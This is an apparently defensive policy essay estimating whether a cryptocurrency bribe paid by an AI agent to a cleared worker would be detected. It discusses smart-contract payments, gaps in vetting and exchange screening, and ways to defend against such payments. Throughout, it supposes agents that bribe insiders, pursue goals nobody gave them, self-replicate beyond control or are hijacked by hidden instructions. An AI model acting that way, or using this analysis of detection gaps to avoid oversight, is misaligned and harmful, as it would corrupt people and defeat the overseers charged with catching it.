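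AISI expected this result to change soon because image generators had improved since the test. It later reported that by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on 11 RepliBench evaluations, compared with less than 5 percent for the best model of early 2023. AISI did not give a separate score for identity checks. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that models still struggled with identity checks, but they were citing the 2025 test.

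There appears to be no public retest, so nobody outside the companies and testing bodies can say how well an agent would do in late 2026. People using AI can beat some checks. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) lists documented cases of AI-generated documents passing automated checks, and describes a seller who pleaded guilty after supplying more than 10,000 such documents. Since tools this good are available, the failures of 2025 are a poor reason to assume that an agent would fail today.

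When an agent pays a bribe, it may not matter much whether the agent can pass an exchange's checks, because an operator can fund its wallet directly and the worker is the one who has to satisfy the exchange.

### Whether pseudonymous payments create new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates three new kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy means that nobody may be able to halt or reverse an agent's payments. Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to connect a harmful payment to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made it. This could also prevent researchers from learning how common the problem is.

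A criminal who does a job for a stranger cannot sue if the stranger refuses to pay. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold funds, can remove that risk by paying automatically as soon as the job is done. Marino and Juels expect this automaticity to help agents recruit collaborators, who might include corrupt politicians or people selling stolen passwords. The offer could stay open even after the agent that made it no longer exists.

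This works only if the program can check whether the job was done. It could check fairly easily that a password works, but it would have trouble verifying that a guard ignored an alarm, because somebody would have to report this truthfully to the blockchain. Allen and colleagues note that a program can confirm which website a piece of data came from, but not whether the data is correct. The contract and its balance would also be on the public ledger, where investigators could find them. For most insiders, an agent would probably have to pay in instalments, as Operation Zero did with Peter Williams.

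Marino and Juels list several objections to their own argument, including that cryptocurrency is less anonymous and easier to stop than they suggest, because exchanges identify customers and issuers freeze tokens. This is a good objection once someone has noticed the crime, as the Binance freezes showed, but a weaker one before then.

They also acknowledge that critics may think fears about misaligned AI are overblown, or may expect developers to solve the problem. The AISI incident makes these views harder to believe about current models, though it happened in a test that few ordinary users could reproduce.

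A single bribe paid by an AI agent is mostly a familiar crime with a new perpetrator, because a human payer can be just as anonymous. Marino and Juels reply to this objection that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may pursue goals nobody gave them. Scale would matter if one agent approached thousands of workers at once, but every worker who refused would also be a possible witness.

Allen and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to resist being shut down, and find that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which they call automation. The agent still needs a computer to run on, and whoever controls that computer can turn it off. An AI-run wallet will therefore often lead an investigator to an operator, a hosting company or a model developer with records of its own.

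The two works are less opposed than they sound. Ari Juels co-wrote one and co-edited the other, and the survey also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents". The survey, again citing RepliBench, says agents cannot yet copy themselves to outside computers, but a later study by Palisade Research weakens that claim. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert called the ability "no longer a purely theoretical capability", though others thought it too early to panic. Allen and colleagues say that if an agent did run beyond anyone's control, it would be unclear whom the law could reach.

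### Recognising and registering agents

Marino and Juels suggest that analysts look for agentic "signatures", patterns that show software rather than a person made a transaction. They propose this as a topic for research and give no error rates.

Job posts on RentAHuman give a rough idea of how software accounts might be recognized. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the busiest software account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some accounts reused the same wording, and some posts told workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. Speed alone was much less informative, since 34 of the 75 pairs of consecutive posts less than a minute apart within the same type of channel came from the ordinary website.

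Patterns like these can suggest automation, but exchanges and trading programs are automated too, as the Binance laundering probably was. A timing pattern also takes more than one payment to establish, so this analysis can't be applied to a single payment of $5,000.

The posts themselves may be easier to screen. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts, and applied them to the 303 posts. The rules flagged 52 posts, and they considered only one a false alarm. But they wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same posts. The 51 correct alarms are also hard to reconcile with the paper's six categories of abuse, which add up to 35 posts.

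Other proposals would have agents identify themselves. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, sets up public registers where agents can list who they are and build a reputation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a "passport" that records an agent's components and lets others check whether an output came from that agent. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a way for agents to prove their identities without relying on a central company.

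Businesses have started on simpler versions. In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks launched a product that lists a company's agents and gives each one credentials for a single task, which it cancels when the task ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that such credentials show which agent is acting and what it can access, but that contracts determine its legal authority. Banks and card networks are working on "know your agent" checks (Gordon, *Know your agent*, 2026). Hong Kong has begun testing ways to identify customers' agents (PYMNTS, *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows*, 2026). Ant International offers a business account that agents can use within set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026).

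Registration would help most if a company's own agent went beyond its instructions, because investigators would know at once whose agent it was. It would help much less against someone who deliberately set up an agent to bribe people, because that person would have no reason to register it and a worker expecting a bribe would be unlikely to ask for proof of registration. Even an accurate register gives little indication of what an agent will do next. Allen and colleagues therefore favour limits that take effect before or during a payment, such as spending caps and automatic suspension when an agent starts spending unusually fast.

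Marino and Juels also propose that platforms ask for proof of human approval when a payment looks abnormal, perhaps through a fingerprint or face scan on a phone. They warn that an agent might persuade a person to approve a payment without understanding it. A platform could request approval only for payments it handles, so this check would not cover an agent that held its own keys and paid the worker directly.

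## Would a payment from an AI-run wallet to a worker surface?

The payment would probably not surface before the harm was done, unless analysts had already flagged the wallet or somebody talked. The chance depends mostly on where the AI's money came from, what the worker does with it and who else knows. In the three versions of the invented bribe below, the worker receives $5,000 in stablecoins and holds a US security clearance, so the government checks their finances more closely than most employers could.

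### Three payments and who would see them

If the AI-run wallet holds money from a known theft and pays straight into the worker's account at an exchange, the exchange's software can raise an alert within seconds, and the exchange already has the worker's name. This is the best case for an investigator, but it depends on analysts keeping up with the stolen money. If the money moved as fast as it did after the Binance theft, the exchange might get an alert only when it screened the deposit again later. Staff would probably take the worker for a money launderer, and wouldn't suspect a bribe unless they asked about the worker's job.

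An AI can also earn money lawfully. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose wallet held a meme token, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. The agent promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Suppose a wallet like this pays the worker $250 a week for 20 weeks, and the worker sells the tokens at an exchange. The exposure score is zero, and the deposits look like pay from a part-time job. The exchange could see that they all came from one sender, but many freelancers also have only one client.

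If the worker never converts the tokens, no exchange or bank handles them. But the tokens stay on the public ledger, and the worker has to keep the private key somewhere. Police who seized the worker's phone might find the key and recover the bribe.

| Who might notice | Stolen money, paid into the exchange account | Lawful earnings, small weekly sums | Tokens never converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | An alert with the worker's name, if analysts have labelled the source | Small deposits from one unflagged sender | Nothing |
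| Bank | Dollars from the exchange, unless it blocks the account | Small transfers from the exchange | Nothing |
| Tax authority | Possibly nothing, since exchanges can leave out small yearly stablecoin totals | Possibly nothing, for the same reason | No report from an exchange |
| Employer | Nothing, unless officials pass it on | Nothing | Nothing |

The employer is more likely to notice what the worker does in return for the payment than the payment itself. The Department of Defense's *Personnel Vetting Records System* (2018), a public notice of the records the department may hold, covers government network monitoring that can capture keystrokes, screen images, emails and exported data. Such monitoring could catch a worker who copies files, but probably not one who leaves a door open.

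Colleagues may notice unusual spending, but $5,000 doesn't change how someone lives. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Peter Williams spent that much on four pieces of luggage. He also bought a Tesla and a Porsche, but there is no public evidence that his spending led to his detection.

### What a clearance holder must disclose

Since November 2020, the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) has required staff with clearances or sensitive jobs to report any cryptocurrency that is "foreign state-backed, hosted, or managed" and any wallet at a foreign exchange. They would not normally have to report an account at a US exchange or bitcoin in a wallet on their own phone. The memo does not make clear whether a stablecoin from a private foreign company counts as foreign-managed.

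The security office must then pass on the name of the currency or exchange, the country of concern and the value. The memo does not require a blockchain address, so even an honest declaration would not let officials look up the worker's payments on the ledger.

The memo generally does not cover industrial contractors, who follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020). This rule applies the same government-wide reporting directive to all contractor staff with clearances, including the requirement to report foreign travel and contacts.

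The directive also requires people cleared above the Secret level to report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, according to *Foreign Property, Foreign Bank Accounts, and Inherited Assets*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.net blog. At the Secret level, the reportable financial items are bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue. Neither group would have to report a $5,000 payment simply because it was a gain. People at every level must report certain foreign contacts, but a worker hired online by an AI may not know who runs it or where.

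The security clearance questionnaire has also been vague about cryptocurrency. *Can Your Cryptocurrency Get a Clearance*, an early analysis by the law firm Steptoe, found it unclear which of the form's categories of "foreign financial interests" would apply. The government used the same three forms for more than 30 years. In April 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets cleared workers, began rolling out a replacement, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026).

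Few people who take a bribe will declare it, even if the disclosure form is clear. But where disclosure is required, failing to declare a foreign account is itself a breach, so officials can act without first proving what the money was for.

### What continuous vetting receives

Under continuous vetting, the government repeatedly checks for new information about people with clearances. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* says the automated checks use criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating.

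The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives a more detailed list in its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), with seven categories: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. It does not mention exchange accounts or blockchain data. The Department of Defense's notice allows its system to hold tax information, bank and investment balances, and records of suspicious currency transactions, but does not mention exchanges or ledgers either. Both documents are at least six years old, and the government may have other arrangements that it does not publish.

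Vetting officials can get some information from exchanges indirectly. The ClearanceJobs Blog lists FinCEN, which collects suspicious activity reports, among the financial sources that the system checks. ClearanceJobs says the government will see any transaction that a financial institution flags as suspicious under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. So if the worker's exchange filed a report about the stolen money, vetting officials could learn of it. They probably wouldn't learn of the weekly payments, and no exchange could report the tokens that the worker never converted.

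These checks are designed mainly to find people who need money. The questions about personal finances in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, are all about debt. That focus makes sense, because several of the soldiers accused of spying in Taiwan were in debt or looking for loans. But if a worker used a bribe to pay off an overdue loan, their credit report would improve.

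Contractors' security now depends more on automated checks. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations of industrial contractors in April and instead requires a new questionnaire every five years. A worker who took a bribe just after completing the questionnaire might not face routine questions again for almost five years.

It is hard to say how well continuous vetting finds insiders. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, called the effectiveness of such programmes "somewhat obscure" because most results were not public. ODNI acknowledges there is "no guarantee" the checks can prevent leaks.

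### A rough estimate

A payment stays hidden only if every channel that could reveal it fails. If the channels are independent, the chance that it surfaces is

*P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)(1 − v)(1 − t)*

where *s*, *r*, *v* and *t* are the chances that it surfaces before the harm through screening software, suspicious activity reports, vetting and tips. Nobody has measured these chances for bribes. As an illustration, assume 2 percent for screening, 5 percent for reports, 5 percent for vetting and 10 percent for tips. The calculation is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.204, or about 20 percent.

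| Channel | Assumed chance | Total without this channel | Total if its chance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 2% | 19% | 22% |
| Reports | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| Vetting | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| Tips | 10% | 12% | 29% |

Tips matter most in this example, mainly because it assumes they are the most likely to work. If only one of the four channels improved, its chance of exposing the payment would have to rise a great deal, to roughly 40 percent, for the payment to have an even chance of surfacing.

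The 20 percent figure best fits the weekly payments from lawful earnings. If the money came from a known theft, screening might have a 60 percent chance of catching it, which would raise the total to 68 percent. If the worker never converted the tokens, screening and reports would have no chance of catching the payment. Vetting would still have a 1 percent chance and tips 10 percent, for a total of 11 percent. Screening can therefore change the total most, but only when analysts have already linked the wallet to a crime.

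The channels are not really independent, because a screening alert may lead the exchange to file a report, and vetting officials may learn about the deposit only from that report. If vetting caught only payments that an exchange or bank had already reported, it would add nothing, and the total would fall to 16 percent. With these four assumed chances, the total could range from 10 percent, if tips caught everything the other channels caught, to 22 percent, if no two channels caught the same payment.

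The government already collects a statistic that could help measure this overlap. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) includes the number of vetting alerts that officials had not already learned about from the worker or someone else. A similar count for bribery cases would show how much each channel adds.

These estimates leave out payments that surface after the harm. If later inquiries uncovered half of the missed bribes, then of 100 bribes, about 20 would surface in time to prevent the harm, 40 would surface too late and 40 would never surface.

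### Five real cases among 1,005 alerts

Flagging more payments would raise the chance of finding a bribe, but it would also put more honest workers under suspicion. Suppose 10 of 100,000 workers have taken a bribe, and a detection system catches half of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. About 1,005 workers would be flagged, and only five of them, or about one in 200, would have taken a bribe.

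If each alert took four hours to review, staff would spend about 800 hours for every bribed worker they found. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 honest workers.

A second check could help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose investigators ran an equally accurate test on the flagged workers. On average, this would leave 2.5 bribed workers and 10 honest ones flagged, so one alert in five would be real, but the two checks together would miss three-quarters of the bribes.

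The number of alerts in this example is realistic. Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, another guide on the ClearedJobs.net blog. At that rate, 100,000 workers would produce 1,130 alerts a quarter. These alerts can be about debts, arrests or travel, so presumably very few involve a bribe.

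ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 industry employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. If the same rate applied to everyone, officials would have to handle about 43,000 alerts every three months.

Honest workers can suffer even if officials eventually clear them. LaToya Coleman, who manages security at the defence contractor MANTECH, told an advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. Suspicious activity reports also flag many innocent people. ClearanceJobs gives recreational gamblers, small business owners and people with connections abroad as examples.

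ODNI says officials use alerts only as leads and take no action without further review. This is an important protection, but it doesn't help someone who misses out on a job while waiting for the review.

### When the payer is an AI

Police who catch a human payer can offer a lighter sentence in return for the names of everyone the person bribed, but they can't do this with an AI. A human payer may also have partners or friends who report the scheme, whereas an AI could work without any. If this cut the chance of a tip from 10 to 5 percent, the total in the earlier estimate would fall from 20 to 16 percent.

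But the AI's developer or host may keep logs of what it does. If that company also had a 20 percent chance of noticing the plan while the agent was running, the total in the original estimate would rise from 20 to 36 percent, or to 33 percent with the lower chance of a tip. Like the other figures, the company's 20 percent chance is only an assumption, and it would not apply to an agent that someone ran on their own computers without logs.

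Investigators who start with the payment also have to find out which company to ask, because the ledger does not identify the agent's host or even show that the payer was an AI. The worker's phone could supply that information if it contains the agent's messages or details of the account that hired the worker.

Logs could also show who was responsible when an agent hires people for harmful work. Mehta and Deshkumar describe three ways this might happen: a person may have told the agent to do it, the agent may have misused the freedom its operator gave it, or an attacker may have hijacked it with hidden instructions. The payment to the worker could look the same in all three cases.

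An AI could also pay many more people than a human could manage. The 303 job posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected from RentAHuman offered places for 12,049 workers, and a single post could offer 500. If an AI bribed ten workers and each payment had an independent 20 percent chance of surfacing, the chance that at least one would surface is about 89 percent. The real chance would be lower because the payments would not be fully independent, since screening software with no label for the wallet would miss all ten. If tips were the only independent way for payments to surface, and each payment had a 10 percent chance of being revealed by one, the chance would be about 65 percent.

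If all the payments came from the same address, investigators who identified one worker could find the addresses of the others. Identifying the people behind those addresses would take longer, but worker profiles on RentAHuman include wallet addresses, which could help if the AI had recruited people there.

Developers could arrange in advance for a second party to see a wallet's payments. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that require a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent. This would slow routine purchases, and a person who approved hundreds of payments a day might stop reading them. Keeping detailed logs for years would also reduce users' privacy, because the logs would contain the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

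### Which defences would help

Employers could start with tips from workers, who can report an offer no matter how the AI plans to pay. The Department of Defense's memo already requires staff to report certain activities of colleagues, and failing to do so can put their own clearance at risk. That risk could also make people reluctant to admit that they waited too long to report. Luckey and colleagues found that different industries recommended a culture of security awareness.

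Undercover offers would be a more aggressive way to get tips. Investigators could pose as an AI or a foreign buyer, offer some workers money and see who reported it. The main benefit would be that anyone who later received a real offer would have to consider that it might be a test. If this raised the chance of a tip from 10 to 30 percent, the estimated total chance of a payment surfacing would rise from 20 to 38 percent.

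However, undercover offers could tempt people whom no real briber would have approached, and a court might find that investigators had entrapped them. Honest staff could also resent their employer and might then be less willing to report anything. There seems to be little public evidence on the net effect. It would be sensible to make reporting easy and safe first, and to use undercover offers only for the most sensitive jobs.

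Vetting would improve if workers listed their exchange accounts and let the exchanges send alerts to vetting officials. This screening would extend the background and credit checks that workers already consent to when they sign the clearance form. It could catch the stolen money and perhaps the regular weekly payments, but not tokens that never reached an exchange. Workers who often trade cryptocurrency would probably generate many false alerts, so the government would need more reviewers before screening began.

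A rule could also require workers to declare the addresses of wallets they control themselves. Officials could then check those wallets on the public ledger without asking any company, even if the worker never converted the money. But a worker who took a bribe could leave the address off the list. The rule would be more useful after a seized phone revealed an undeclared address, because officials could act on the breach straight away.

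A declared address would reveal much more than a credit report does. Officials could see every payment to and from it, including donations and purchases that have nothing to do with security. If a foreign intelligence service stole the list of declared addresses, it would learn which cleared workers held cryptocurrency and which of them had recently lost a lot of it.

Exchanges and employers could make reports more useful by sharing data directly, which would connect an odd payment with a sensitive job. In the United States, confidentiality law is a major obstacle. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page on bank secrecy, officials may pass on these reports only under FinCEN's guidelines. Sharing data would also reveal innocent employees' private finances to their employers, some of whom might treat any use of cryptocurrency as suspicious.

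Giving exchanges a list of cleared workers would be dangerous too. Criminals have already bribed Coinbase's support workers for customer records, and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to try the same to get the list. It would be safer for exchanges to send reports to the government, where vetting officials could match them to people's jobs. Those officials can already do some of this through FinCEN, but only for people with clearances or sensitive government positions. A private company whose staff had neither would still have to rely on tips and on noticing what the bribed worker did.
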